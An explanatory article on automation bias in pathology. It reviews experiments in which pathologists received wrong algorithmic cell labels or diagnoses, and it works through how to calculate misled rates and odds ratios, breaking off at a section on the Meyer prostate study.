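# Automation bias when pathologists receive incorrect algorithmic suggestions

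## What it means for a wrong suggestion to mislead a pathologist

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion instead of checking it against the evidence. Psychologists first described it in pilots, and later researchers found it in doctors who used a computer's advice to read heart traces or write prescriptions. Pathologists, who diagnose disease by examining tissue, increasingly read images alongside software that suggests a cell label, a percentage or a diagnosis, and some of these suggestions are wrong.

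### The slide and the suggestion

A pathologist's work usually starts with a piece of tissue from a biopsy or an operation. Laboratory staff preserve it, embed it in wax and cut it into slices a few thousandths of a millimeter thick. The slices are almost transparent, so the staff stain them, most often with hematoxylin, which turns cell nuclei blue-purple, and eosin, which turns most of the remaining tissue pink. The pathologist examines the slide through a microscope or as a scanned image on a screen, going back and forth between the overall layout of the tissue and single cells. The pathologist's report names the disease and, for many cancers, gives a grade (roughly, how aggressive the tumor looks). Other doctors choose the treatment largely based on this report.

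Pathologists count cells as part of their job. They count mitotic figures, which are cells seen dividing, to help grade tumors. They also determine the tumor-cell percentage, which is the share of all cells in a tissue area that are tumor cells. It depends on the number of cells, not the area they cover, so a few large tumor cells among many small immune cells make a low percentage even if they fill most of the image. Laboratories want this percentage before a genetic test because a mutation is easy to miss in a sample with few tumor cells. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) lists both counts among the tasks on which deep learning has matched or outperformed medical experts.

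Software can mark a single cell, for instance by drawing a box around a suspected mitotic figure. It can also give a number for a region, such as a tumor-cell percentage, or a diagnosis for the whole slide. The form of the suggestion determines how much work it takes to check. Anyone with the training can look at a boxed cell and decide. Checking a percentage properly would mean counting hundreds of cells, which almost nobody does in routine work. Checking a diagnosis means going over the slide again with the proposed answer already in mind.

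Wrong software output can do harm in two ways. A commission error is acting on a wrong suggestion, as when the software boxes a shrunken, dying cell as a mitotic figure and the pathologist adds it to the count. An omission error is missing something because the software did not flag it, as when a real mitotic figure has no box and the pathologist, who is by now looking mainly at boxes, overlooks it.

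### From cockpits to clinics

The distinction between the two kinds of error comes from aviation research in the 1990s, when computers had taken over much of the navigating and fault-finding in airliners. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of computerized cockpits fly scenarios in which they could make either error. They describe the bias as using the computer's cues as a shortcut instead of looking for information and thinking it through.

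Linda Skitka and colleagues then ran a simpler comparison, published in 1999. They put 80 student volunteers on a basic flight simulator and gave half of them an automated aid, as Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) recounts. Where the aid failed, its users responded far less often than the students who had only their instruments. People followed the aid's wrong advice even after the experimenters had told them that it was not fully reliable, according to Goddard (2012), in *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support*. But *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, which compared the same events with and without an aid, found modestly better performance with the aid on every event where it did not err. The same mix of general benefit and harm in particular cases appears in medicine, so average accuracy is a poor guide to the effect of wrong advice.

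Pilots juggle several tasks, so it was not obvious that findings from the cockpit would apply to a doctor looking at one image. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) tied complacency, the failure to monitor an automated system, to situations in which manual tasks compete with the system for attention. *Automation bias and verification complexity* (Lyell and Coiera, 2017) reviewed the evidence again and found automation bias in single tasks too, typically in diagnosis rather than monitoring, and where the output was laborious to verify. A tumor-cell percentage fits that description fairly well. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) showed both omission and commission errors in an experiment with prescribing software. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still defines the bias much as the aviation researchers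 did, but cautions that its size appears to vary by task, interface and accountability.

### What doctors did before anyone tested pathologists

Almost every later paper cites two numbers from this older literature. Both come from a 2012 systematic review by Kate Goddard and colleagues, which forms part of Goddard's thesis.

A negative consultation is a case in which a correct unaided judgment becomes wrong after wrong advice. Goddard found four comparable studies of doctors and other clinicians using text-based computer support, with negative consultations in 6 to 11% of cases. Friedman and colleagues (1999) had clinicians use two diagnostic programs, and the right diagnosis dropped off their lists in 6% of cases and newly appeared in 12%. The 12% were positive consultations, in which a wrong unaided judgment becomes correct after correct advice. Berner and colleagues (2003) counted 21 switches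 from right to wrong in 272 cases, or 8%. Westbrook and colleagues (2005) found 7%, and McKibbon and Fridsma (2006) found 11%.

The second number is a 26% increase in the risk of a wrong decision when the computer was wrong. Goddard pooled four experiments in which people who saw the faulty output made the error in 231 of 427 cases (54%), compared with 172 of 407 (42%) for people who did not see it. The 26% is a relative increase, and the difference in the raw counts is about 12 percentage points. Later authors, including Rosbach and colleagues, often credit the figure to the 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera, who took it from Goddard. Three of the four experiments were about electrocardiograms. The fourth compared computer-generated with handwritten orders for drug infusions, which are advice only in a somewhat loose sense.

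Lyell and Coiera called the literature fragmented and noted that few studies had tested automation bias statistically against a control condition. None of the studies behind the 6 to 11% range were in pathology, and most did not involve images. Rosbach and colleagues later reported about 7% for pathologists and described it as matching that range, but whether the figures match depends on the denominator used for each percentage.

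### Eight outcomes and two rates

Suppose a pathologist judges an image alone, then sees the software's advice, then gives a final judgment. If each step is either right or wrong, there are eight possible outcomes. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (Casolin, Salim and Newell, 2024) and *Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) both list all eight, under many competing names. The table below uses plain descriptions, and its last column shows an invented experiment with 100 cases.

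| First judgment | Advice | Final judgment | What happened | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Negative consultation | 6 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Pathologist rejects wrong advice | 9 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Error remains | 4 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Pathologist corrects the error despite the advice | 1 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Positive consultation | 12 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Pathologist rejects right advice | 8 |
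| Right | Right | Right | Right answer remains | 59 |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Pathologist drops a right answer despite support | 1 |

There are two natural ways to express the top row as a rate. Write $n_{RWW}$ for the number of cases that went right, wrong, wrong, $n_{RWR}$ for those that went right, wrong, right, and $N$ for all cases. Then

$$\text{share of all cases} = \frac{n_{RWW}}{N} = \frac{6}{100} = 6\%$$

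$$\text{misled rate} = \frac{n_{RWW}}{n_{RWW}+n_{RWR}} = \frac{6}{6+9} = 40\%$$

The misled rate is the number of negative consultations divided by the number of cases in which the unaided judgment was right and the advice wrong, the only cases where a negative consultation can happen. (It equals 1 minus what Casolin and colleagues, following Schemmer and colleagues, call relative self-reliance.) The pathologist in the example follows the wrong advice in two out of five of these cases. The 6% figure is much lower because it also counts the 80 cases in which the software is right and five in which the software and the pathologist's unaided judgment are both wrong. Accuracy over all 100 cases still rises, from 75 right answers to 81.

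The share of all cases in which a pathologist is misled is the misled rate multiplied by the fraction of cases in which the pathologist could be misled. It can therefore change even if the pathologist's behavior stays the same. If better software erred in only 4 of 100 cases, and the pathologist was right beforehand in 3 of those, a misled rate that was still two in five would give a share of 1.2%. Patients would benefit from the rarer errors, but the lower share would not be evidence that the pathologist had become more careful.

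The gap also appears in real data. In Goddard's own experiment, 26 general practitioners wrote prescriptions for 20 scenarios each, saw advice that was wrong 30% of the time, and could then change their prescriptions. They switched from right to wrong 27 times. That is 5.2% of all 520 cases, the figure Goddard compared with the 6 to 11%, and 17.3% of the 156 cases with wrong advice. But the doctors' first answers were right only about half the time. Because Goddard randomized which scenarios got wrong advice, roughly 79 of the 156 should have started from a right answer, which puts the misled rate near 34%. The thesis does not report how many of the 27 switches followed wrong advice, so 34% is best read as a rough ceiling.

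The misled rate has weaknesses too. It rests on few cases, and Campagner and colleagues object to conditional rates of this kind partly because their confidence intervals are wide. With 6 out of 15, the 95% interval runs from about 20% to 64%. The rate also ignores cases in which the pathologist and the software were wrong together. The software's agreement may have reinforced an error that the pathologist would have caught on a second look, but the outcome can't show whether it did. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that reliance cannot be inferred when the first judgment and the advice coincide. Finally, the rate depends on how researchers define "right". This may be simple for a cell label, but for a percentage they have to decide how close counts as correct, and a different margin will give a different misled rate.

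Omission errors fit in the same table when the absence of a flag counts as advice that nothing is there. For example, a case belongs in the top row if a pathologist finds a small tumor unaided but later calls the same image clear because the software marked nothing.

### Planted and natural errors

Experiments on automation bias need wrong suggestions, which can be planted or natural errors. A planted error is a wrong suggestion that researchers insert on purpose. They don't need a working model for this, because they can simply label the suggestions as a model's output. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews a mammography experiment with planted errors, in which 12 of 40 suggestions were wrong and readers' accuracy fell sharply on those images. A natural error is a wrong suggestion that a working model produces by itself. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models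 in infectious-disease medicine, cites an example from practice in which clinicians accepted automated electrocardiogram readings that wrongly reported atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unneeded drugs.

Planting wrong suggestions lets researchers include enough errors to count, choose how large they are, and show the same image with right advice to one person and wrong advice to another, so that differences in image difficulty don't affect the comparison. But it also makes the experiment less realistic. A 30% error rate is high for a product that a hospital would buy, and people who notice it may start to distrust all the suggestions, though in Goddard's study four of the 26 doctors called the advice unreliable and two of those four still gave up right answers. Planted errors may also be cruder than any a real model would produce.

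Natural errors, by contrast, tend to be few, and they often fall on blurred, crowded or ambiguous images, where pathologists fail as well. Suppose that in the invented experiment the pathologist had been right beforehand in only 8 of the 20 cases with wrong advice, instead of 15. The same tendency to give way would then yield about 3 negative consultations instead of 6, because there would be fewer right answers to overturn. However, Goddard's review includes a 2001 study by Moberg and colleagues of computer-aided detection in images, where the software's false alarms looked so unlike human ones that observers easily dismissed them.

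### The reading without advice, and a second one

Calculating any of these rates requires a record of what the same person thought of the same image before or apart from the advice. If a pathologist gives the same wrong answer as the software, that could be automation bias, or it could be the answer the pathologist would have given anyway. In Goddard's pooled data, 42% of the decisions made without the faulty output were wrong in the same way. The electrocardiogram case from practice has no unaided reading for comparison, so the quarter of faulty readings that clinicians accepted must include some they would have misread alone. Campagner and colleagues therefore treat measures that lack a first judgment as measures of agreement only.

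With a separate control group, as in the pooled experiments, researchers can show that wrong advice raises the error rate on average, but they cannot identify whose right answers the advice overturned. To do that, they need each participant to read the images twice. Some researchers ask for the first judgment immediately before they reveal the advice. This keeps everything else constant, but it makes people commit to an answer, which may make them more resistant to the advice. Others separate the readings by a washout period, a gap meant to let memory of the images fade. Rosbach and colleagues used two weeks.

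The gap also allows answers to change for reasons unrelated to the advice. A pathologist who sees the same slide again some weeks later may count differently or choose another grade, even without software. Some right answers will therefore turn wrong on the second reading whatever the advice, and if the advice is also wrong, the case is recorded as a negative consultation. Suppose 10% of right answers would change in this way. In the invented experiment, that is 1.5 of the 15 cases, so the part of the misled rate that the advice could have caused drops from 40% to 30%. If the measured misled rate were 12%, the same correction would leave only 2%.

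A second look gives people time to think again, so Goddard did not let doctors reread a scenario after the advice appeared, even though a real doctor could. Goddard also concedes that some switches from right to wrong may reflect uncertainty alone. A cleaner remedy is to have each pathologist read the images twice without advice and once with it, at equal intervals and in shuffled order. Researchers could then subtract the switches between the two unaided readings from those that follow advice. Each participant would do three readings instead of two, which is 50% more work. Where the task has many possible answers, researchers can get some of the benefit without the extra reading by checking whether the new wrong answer is the one the software proposed, because a random lapse would often produce a different one. This check doesn't help when there are only two possible answers, such as tumor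 or no tumor, because every lapse from the right answer then matches the software's wrong one.

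## 2020: False cell labels planted among correct ones

Deep-learning models for microscope images learn from large numbers of cells that experts have labeled. Because labeling every cell from scratch is slow, some teams let software label the cells first and ask experts only to correct the result. Christian Marzahl and colleagues planted false labels among correct ones to find out which errors pathologists miss when they work this way.

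*Are fast labeling methods reliable?* (2020) describes an experiment in which ten trained pathology experts worked through the same images twice. They first labeled the cells unaided, then two weeks later corrected labels already placed on the images. The researchers told them that a computer had made these labels and did not mention planting any errors. Over both sessions, the experts labeled 26,015 cells on 1,200 images, or 60 images per expert per session.

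### Three tasks on animal cells

In the equine asthma task, the experts sorted cells into types that are fairly easy to tell apart. The planted errors were cells labeled as the wrong type.

For the task on lung bleeding, they graded scavenger cells in fluid from horses' lungs. These cells take up iron after a bleed, and a special stain turns the iron blue, so each cell is graded from zero to four by how blue it looks. The team used the kinds of flaws they had tested in a smaller trial in 2019: grades one step too high, missing labels, and typical software errors such as two labels on one cell.

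The third task was to find mitotic figures in mast cell tumors, which are among the most common skin tumors in dogs. The team marked some non-dividing cells as mitotic figures and deleted the marks from some real ones. The correct labels came from a public dataset described in *A large-scale dataset for mitotic figure assessment on whole slide images* (Bertram, Aubreville and colleagues, 2019). One veterinary pathologist searched each slide twice, a second judged the cells without seeing the first one's verdicts, and they settled their disagreements together. A "false" figure is therefore one that two pathologists agreed to reject, though other pathologists might accept it. Bertram and colleagues cite earlier studies in which raters disagreed on 17 to 34% of individual figures.

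### False figures did more harm than missing ones

Marzahl's team split the planted errors in the mitosis task into three levels of difficulty. The experts left 71, 77 and 84% of the false mitotic labels in place. They had marked 14, 17 and 26% of the same cells as mitotic when working unaided. They restored 18, 26 and 41% of the deleted true mitotic figures, compared with the 26, 43 and 66% they had found unaided.

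The unaided session makes it possible to subtract the errors that the experts would have made anyway. Write $u$ for the share of wrong judgments without suggestions and $a$ for the share of wrong judgments on the same cells with the planted error. Then

$$\text{excess error} = a - u, \qquad \text{misled rate} \ge \frac{a-u}{1-u}$$

The second expression is only a lower limit, because the published rates are averages and don't show which expert changed which answer. If 17 of every 100 judgments were wrong at first and 77 later, at least 60 must have gone from right to wrong. Since 83 were right at first, the misled rate is at least 60 out of 83, or 72%. The table applies this calculation to all six groups, ordered by how well the experts did unaided.

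| Planted error | Wrong unaided | Wrong with planted error | Excess (points) | Misled rate, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False figure, least deceptive | 14% | 71% | 57 | 66% |
| False figure, middle | 17% | 77% | 60 | 72% |
| False figure, most deceptive | 26% | 84% | 58 | 78% |
| Deleted figure, easiest to find | 34% | 59% | 25 | 38% |
| Deleted figure, middle | 57% | 74% | 17 | 40% |
| Deleted figure, hardest to find | 74% | 82% | 8 | 31% |

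False marks did about twice as much harm as deletions, judging by the misled rate (72% against 36% on average). The excess errors average 58 percentage points for commission and 17 for omission, a ratio of three and a half. That ratio somewhat overstates the contrast because the experts found fewer than half of the deleted figures on their own, so they had fewer right answers to lose. The misled rate allows for this. Even the 36% is slightly above the rough ceiling of 34% for Goddard's general practitioners.

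Random lapses between the two readings can't explain much of this, because they go in both directions and should leave the overall error rate about the same.

The results probably differ because the two kinds of error change the expert's work in different ways. Unaided, an expert makes a false mark only after noticing a cell, mistaking it for a mitotic figure and clicking on it. When the false mark is already there, the expert makes the same mistake by doing nothing, and avoiding it means disagreeing with the computer and deleting the mark. When the label of a real figure has been deleted, the expert has to search the tissue and add a mark, as in the unaided session. The main change is that the image already looks finished, which may make the expert less inclined to search.

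Some support for this comes from outside pathology. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 online workers check emissions numbers that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports. The half who had to supply the right number whenever they called one wrong called slightly fewer numbers wrong than the others did. In *Computer-assisted mitotic count using a deep learning–based algorithm improves interobserver reproducibility*, Bertram, Aubreville and colleagues (2021) found that 23 pathologists missed 38% fewer mitotic figures when they used a working model on the same type of dog tumor but had to place every mark themselves, and their false marks hardly changed.

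### What makes a false label easy to check

In the asthma task, the experts corrected 78% of the changed labels, compared with the 86% of cells they had classified correctly unaided. The excess error is 8 percentage points and the misled rate is at least 9%, a small effect compared with that of false mitotic figures.

The difficulty of the cells doesn't quite explain why the experts let 22% of the wrong labels stand on asthma cells but 71% on the least deceptive false figures. Unaided, they judged 86% of the cells correctly in both groups, since they marked only 14% of these false figures. The excess also barely changed as the false figures became more deceptive.

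Being right may have meant different things in the two tasks. Experts had to look at an asthma cell and name its type to be right, but they could be right about a non-dividing cell by leaving it unmarked, even if they had never noticed it. Once the planted mark drew their attention to that cell, they had to make a decision about it, and it may be hard to classify. If so, part of the 57 points comes from pointing at the cell and would have appeared even if the computer had offered no opinion.

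Marzahl's experiment had no session with unlabeled boxes, which would have separated the effect of pointing to a cell from the effect of labeling it. Its excess commission errors are therefore best read as the combined effect of both. Bertram and colleagues had effectively used unlabeled boxes when they made their collection, since the second pathologist saw where the first had marked cells but not what the first had called them. They recognized that this might bias the second pathologist, but accepted it because they thought missing rare figures was the greater danger.

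The pattern reversed for the lung-bleeding cells. In *Fooling the Crowd with Deep Learning-based Methods*, Marzahl, Aubreville and colleagues (2019) gave 20 small images to 20 people, who ranged from computer scientists with no training in cells to experienced veterinary pathologists. The participants restored 74% of the deleted cells and fixed 86% of the software's own mistakes, but they left 67% of the raised grades uncorrected. A missing label is easy to notice on a small image with a handful of large cells, while a grade that is one step too high is harder to notice because neighboring grades shade into each other. The trial has no unaided error rate for exactly those cells, but unaided participants graded about a third of all cells wrongly, so the excess error for raised grades may be near 34 percentage points.

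The labeling software made wrong labels harder to spot by tinting every labeled cell, which changed the color that participants had to judge. Many of them kept switching the tint on and off to see the cell underneath. Skill did not visibly protect participants from wrong labels. The four experience groups performed about the same, and the two highest scorers, a veterinary pathologist and a cytologist, did about two points worse with the computer's labels than without them because they accepted raised grades. Marzahl and colleagues concluded that experts should use such labels to correct cell locations, not to catch wrong grades.

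*Bias in the Loop* reports a similar gradient. The workers caught 82% of swapped or invented digits and about 77% of numbers taken from the wrong year or category, all of which they could check against the table on the screen. They caught only 31% of the errors that broke one of the written rules for what to count. But Beck and colleagues had no unaided group, and the workers did even worse (21%) on a correct number that took the same kind of knowledge to confirm. Workers who accept wrong numbers and reject correct ones may be misunderstanding the rule rather than showing automation bias.

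The false labels that survived in Marzahl's two studies were ones that an expert couldn't settle by looking at the cell. Experts can immediately reject a wrong name on a distinctive cell, but when they doubt the label on a borderline nucleus, or a grade of three that may be a two, they have only their own judgment to weigh against the computer's label. This kind of ambiguity may therefore be a better explanation than difficulty in general. Lyell and colleagues had expected more complex prescribing tasks to produce more omission and commission errors, but found no effect.

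### How much of the improvement came with the labels

Although the experts accepted some false labels, the suggestions brought their work much closer to the reference labels overall. In the mitosis task, the overlap between their labels and the reference labels rose from 0.43 to 0.70, where 1 is a perfect match, and the experts also finished faster.

But the gain is partly an artifact. Most of the suggestions were the reference labels themselves, with planted errors mixed in, so an expert could score well by leaving them alone. Suppose the reference had 100 labels, and the researchers deleted ten and added ten false ones. An expert who accepted every suggestion without looking at the images would share 90 labels with the reference, out of 110 cells marked by either, for an overlap of 0.82. The rise to 0.70 therefore shows mainly that the experts kept most of the correct labels. It poorly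 predicts how much they would gain from a real model, which would make its own mistakes.

In the 2019 trial, the labels did come from a working model, apart from the planted flaws. Three veterinary pathologists set the reference by majority vote. Participants' accuracy rose only from 67% to 74%, while the model alone reached 86%. Their time per image fell from 106 to 74 seconds.

A weaker version of the problem arises whenever a model has learned from labels that come from the same source as those used to score people. If the model has learned a mistake from those labels, people gain points for agreeing with it and lose them for disagreeing. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, tested how much this matters with 51 high-school students who looked for arthritis in knee X-rays. The model's help raised their accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3%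 when they were scored against the public labels it had learned from. Accuracy rose from 78.4% to 80.8% when they were scored against a separate panel of radiologists, a difference that could be due to chance. The panel is an imperfect standard, since its members agreed poorly before they conferred and then set aside 23 of the 50 images as indeterminate. Still, about half of the apparent benefit depended on which labels were used for scoring.

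Agreement between experts has the same weakness. It rose in both of Marzahl's studies, but people who start from identical labels and change few of them will agree even where the labels are wrong.

None of this affects the excess errors in the table, which include only cells where the suggestion contradicted the reference. Experts gained nothing by following the suggestion on those cells.

### Order, numbers and symmetric errors

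All ten experts worked unaided first and with the computer's labels second, so anything else that changed over those two weeks could have affected the error rates. Practice and memory of the images should have helped in the second session, which would make the true effect larger than the measured one. Boredom would have increased errors in the second session, making the true effect smaller. The 2019 trial is reassuring because it randomized the order. Participants' unaided accuracy averaged 68% when they worked unaided first and 67% when they worked with the computer's labels first, and they still accepted two thirds of the raised grades.

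The group of ten experts is small, which matters more for the small effects than for the large ones. If all ten judged the same cells, one expert could shift the average error rate by at most 10 points, and only by going from no errors to getting every cell wrong. A rise of 57 points or more would require more errors from at least six experts. One careless expert could account for the 8-point excess in the asthma task or for the hardest deleted figures.

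The use of dog and horse cells is probably a minor limitation for the mitosis task. Pathologists look for the same features in dividing human and dog cells, and the 17 to 34% disagreement between raters covers both dog mast cell tumors and human breast cancer.

A more important limitation is that the experts were labeling cells rather than diagnosing patients. They were told to correct a computer's draft, had many cells to label, and were not responsible for a patient's care. Looking back on this work in *Computer Vision News*, Marzahl (2022) wrote that experts' bias toward accepting such labels has important implications for clinical routine. That may well be true, but a pathologist who signs a report might check more carefully than one who is helping to build a dataset.

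A diagnosis also usually depends on the count of dividing cells rather than on any single cell. The researchers added and removed figures in equal numbers, a limitation they acknowledge, so the errors can offset each other in the count. Suppose they had planted ten false figures and deleted ten true ones, and the experts behaved as they did on average over the three levels. Unaided, the experts would count about 1.9 of the false figures and 4.5 of the true ones, or 6.4 in all. With the planted errors, they would count 7.7 false and 2.8 true, or 10.6. That total is close to the correct count of 10, although almost three quarters of the cells in it would not be dividing.

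The balance may also help explain why the planted errors did not make models trained on the experts' corrected labels less accurate. There is no reason to expect real software to err equally in both directions. If it only added false figures, the ten in the example would raise the count by about six compared with an unaided reading. For dog mast cell tumors, Bertram and colleagues used a published cutoff of five figures in a standard area to separate a better outlook from a worse one, so an error of that size could by itself put a dog in the wrong group.

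## 2020 to 2022: Wrong liver cancer suggestions and a test of trust in Gleason advice

Marzahl's experts were correcting labels for a dataset. In the same year, Kiani, Uyumazturk and colleagues (2020) at Stanford University tested how pathologists respond to software that proposes a diagnosis and makes natural errors. Their study, *Impact of a deep learning assistant on the histopathologic classification*, had 11 pathologists distinguish between two liver cancers with and without a model's help. Later papers often cite it alongside a prostate cancer experiment by Meyer, Khademi and colleagues (2022), *Impact of artificial intelligence on pathologists' decisions*. But the two studies answer different questions, because the Stanford model was wrong in about one reading in six, while Meyer's participants saw only correct advice.

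### Two liver cancers and a model that was sometimes wrong

Hepatocellular carcinoma, which resembles the liver's main working cells, accounts for about 70% of cancers that arise in the liver. Cholangiocarcinoma, which resembles the bile ducts, accounts for about 15%. Telling them apart matters because a liver transplant is a common treatment for hepatocellular carcinoma but is often ruled out for cholangiocarcinoma. Even specialists in digestive-tract pathology can find the distinction hard.

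To use the assistant, a pathologist viewed the slide on a screen, cropped one or more patches of tumor and uploaded them. Within seconds, the assistant returned a probability for each cancer and a heat map of the areas that best fitted each diagnosis. The pathologist then recorded a final answer.

Everyone read the same 80 slides twice, at least two weeks apart. They had the assistant for half of the slides in the first session and for the other half in the second, so practice can't explain the results.

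The pathologists were right in 89.8% of readings without the assistant and 91.4% with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Kiani and colleagues found a significant improvement (p = 0.045) after leaving out two pathologists who fitted none of their three experience groups. But those two had the highest unaided accuracy as a group and got worse with the assistant, going from 155 right answers out of 160 to 149. Leaving them out was bound to make the assistant look better, so the result for all 11 is more reliable.

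### What an odds ratio of 0.253 means

The assistant's effect on accuracy depended on whether its suggestion was right. Kiani and colleagues report this effect as odds ratios, which compare the odds of a right diagnosis with and without the assistant. The odds are the number of right diagnoses divided by the number of wrong ones, so someone who gets nine slides out of ten right has odds of 9. The odds were 4.289 times as high with the assistant as without it when the suggestion was correct, and 0.253 times as high when it was wrong.

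This does not mean that wrong advice made pathologists only a quarter as likely to be right. Their unaided accuracy of 89.8% corresponds to odds of about 8.8, and converting the reduced odds back into a probability gives

$$\frac{0.898}{0.102}\approx 8.8, \qquad 8.8\times 0.253\approx 2.23, \qquad \frac{2.23}{1+2.23}\approx 69\%$$

So a pathologist who is normally right 90% of the time would be right 69% of the time after wrong advice. The 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.126 to 0.507, which corresponds to accuracies from 53% to 82%. The same calculation for correct advice gives 97%, a smaller change because accuracy was already close to its maximum.

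The pathologists' actual accuracy after wrong advice was lower than 69%. Kiani and colleagues report assisted accuracy separately for easier and harder tumors, and those rates work out to 79 right answers in 139 readings with wrong advice, or 57%. The difference is probably because the model was wrong more often on slides that pathologists also find hard. About a quarter of its wrong suggestions were for grade 3 tumors, compared with a tenth of its right ones. The cells of these tumors have lost most of the features that reveal where they came from.

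### How the average hid both effects

Without the assistant, the pathologists were right on an estimated 84% of the same 139 slide readings. This estimate comes from dividing the odds behind that 57% by the odds ratio, 0.253. It is rough because the odds ratio comes from a statistical model that adjusts for differences between slides and pathologists. Still, adding a similar estimate for the readings with correct advice gives about 794 right answers without the assistant, close to the true total of 790.

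| | Model right (741 readings) | Model wrong (139 readings) | All 880 readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right without the assistant | about 673 (91%) | about 117 (84%) | 790 (90%) |
| Right with the assistant | 725 (98%) | 79 (57%) | 804 (91%) |
| Change | about +52 | about −38 | +14 |

The pathologists gained about 52 right answers where the model was right and lost about 38 where it was wrong. The average shows only the net gain of 14. Each wrong suggestion did roughly four times as much harm as each right one did good (27 percentage points against 7), but right suggestions were about five times as common:

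$$0.842\times 7.0 - 0.158\times 27.3 \approx 1.6 \text{ percentage points}$$

By the same arithmetic, the assistant would have lowered the pathologists' accuracy if the model had been right less than about 80% of the time and they had reacted in the same way. The model was right 84% of the time, not far above that threshold. *Impact of AI recommendation correctness on diagnostic accuracy in clinical decision-making* (Kücking, Busch and colleagues, 2026) found the same two opposite effects outside pathology.

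The table also gives a misled rate. In cases where the model was wrong, about 117 answers were right without the assistant, and at least 38 of these (32%) became wrong with it. Using the ends of the odds ratio's interval instead would give 21% or 38%. The 32% rate is close to the 36% for deleted mitotic figures in Marzahl's experiment and far below the 72% for false ones.

A more recent trial gives a similar figure from a direct count. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had eight pathologists diagnose 658 lung cases with and without a model, four weeks apart. In 120 readings with wrong model output, the pathologists' final answer matched that output 93 times, but in most of those 93 they had also been wrong without the model. They had been right without it in 34 of the 120 readings and gave up the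 right answer in 12 of those 34, a misled rate of 35%.

### How much of the harm came from the advice

Kiani's assistant analyzed only the patches that the pathologists uploaded, so its errors depended partly on which patches they chose. A pathologist who had already misread a slide might upload an atypical area of tumor, which would make the model more likely to be wrong too. Some of the 38 lost answers could therefore have been wrong before the advice appeared. The unaided reading of the same slide doesn't rule this out, because the pathologist may have looked at a different area that day.

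Kiani and colleagues also suggest that pathologists may have chosen patches less carefully when they found the diagnosis obvious, since they had to upload one anyway. This would have the opposite effect, because careless choices would lead to wrong suggestions on easy slides, where hardly anyone would follow them. Wrong advice would then look less harmful than it is on the slides where pathologists need help. It isn't clear which effect was larger. A model that analyzes the whole slide by itself, which the team suggests for future work, would avoid both.

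The pathologists saw probabilities, and the team counted a suggestion as wrong whenever the average probability over the uploaded patches favored the wrong cancer. A suggestion giving the wrong cancer 55% would therefore count the same as one giving it 98%, although the weaker suggestion is much easier to resist.

Kiani and colleagues suspect that the pathologists relied on the model more when the slide was difficult. On grade 3 tumors, accuracy was 76% unaided and 31% with wrong advice. On grades 1 and 2, it was 92% unaided and 65% with wrong advice. The fall in percentage points is much larger for the difficult tumors, but the odds of a correct answer fall by similar factors, about seven and six. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the difficult group, because the unaided figures cover all slides of each grade, not just those the model got wrong. The published interval for the 76%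 implies only 110 readings, from ten slides. These results are therefore weak evidence that people follow wrong advice more readily when the image is ambiguous.

The claim that both effects held at every experience level needs similar caution. The statistical model adjusts for experience but estimates a single effect of advice for all participants. Showing that specialists were as easily misled as trainees would require a separate estimate for each group, and the three digestive-tract specialists probably saw only about 40 wrong suggestions between them.

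### Gleason advice that was always correct

Meyer and colleagues studied how willing pathologists are to use a computer's advice, and whether knowing more about the algorithm makes them use it more. They chose the Gleason grade, which describes how far a prostate tumor's glands have lost their normal structure and helps doctors decide whether to treat the cancer or monitor it. Pathologists often disagree on this grade, so advice could plausibly make a difference.

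The 116 participants, who included practicing and retired pathologists and students, graded three sets of four prostate biopsies in an online survey. For one set, they had no advice. For another, they saw a recommended grade and read that it came from an algorithm. For the third, they also saw the algorithm's accuracy rate and some information about how it worked.

Accuracy was 87% without advice and 92% with it, and participants also answered faster with advice. The added information made no significant difference.

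According to CAP Today's *Use of artificial intelligence in clinical diagnosis* (2022), the researchers used a mock algorithm that always recommended the correct grade, as set by consensus. A participant who copied every recommendation would have scored 100%. Of the eight possible outcomes in the table at the start, only the four with right advice could occur. The misled rate can't be calculated because its denominator would be zero.

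In *Artificial intelligence assistance significantly improves Gleason grading of prostate biopsies by pathologists*, 14 observers graded 160 biopsies with and without a working model. Their agreement with an expert reference was 0.799 without the model and 0.872 with it, where 1 is perfect agreement. The model would have made some mistakes, but this average, like Kiani's overall accuracy, combines the cases in which the model helped with any in which it misled someone.

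Meyer and colleagues report an odds ratio of 13.30 for the effect of advice, which is hard to reconcile with the percentages. An increase in accuracy from 87% to 92% raises the odds of a correct answer from 6.7 to 11.5, a ratio of about 1.7. Applying 13.30 directly to the 87% would give an accuracy of almost 99%. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence, With and Without Information, on Pathologists’ Decisions*, an earlier version of the paper, describes a statistical analysis that allows for differences between participants and between images. Such an analysis can produce a larger odds ratio than the raw percentages, but a gap this wide is surprising. The 5-point difference is the safer guide to how much the advice helped.

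Meyer's participants were not especially willing to rely on the advice, either. They got 13% of answers wrong without it and 8% wrong when shown the correct grade. If the three sets of slides were equally hard, the advice removed only about 38% of the errors they would have made alone. In Kiani's experiment, correct advice removed about 76% (52 of an estimated 68 errors). The comparison is loose, because Kiani's liver pathologists had only two answers to choose from and the participants and settings were very different.

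### "Regardless of accuracy"

Even so, Meyer and colleagues write that their results suggest pathologists are willing to rely on AI "regardless of accuracy or explanations", a claim that could mean two things.

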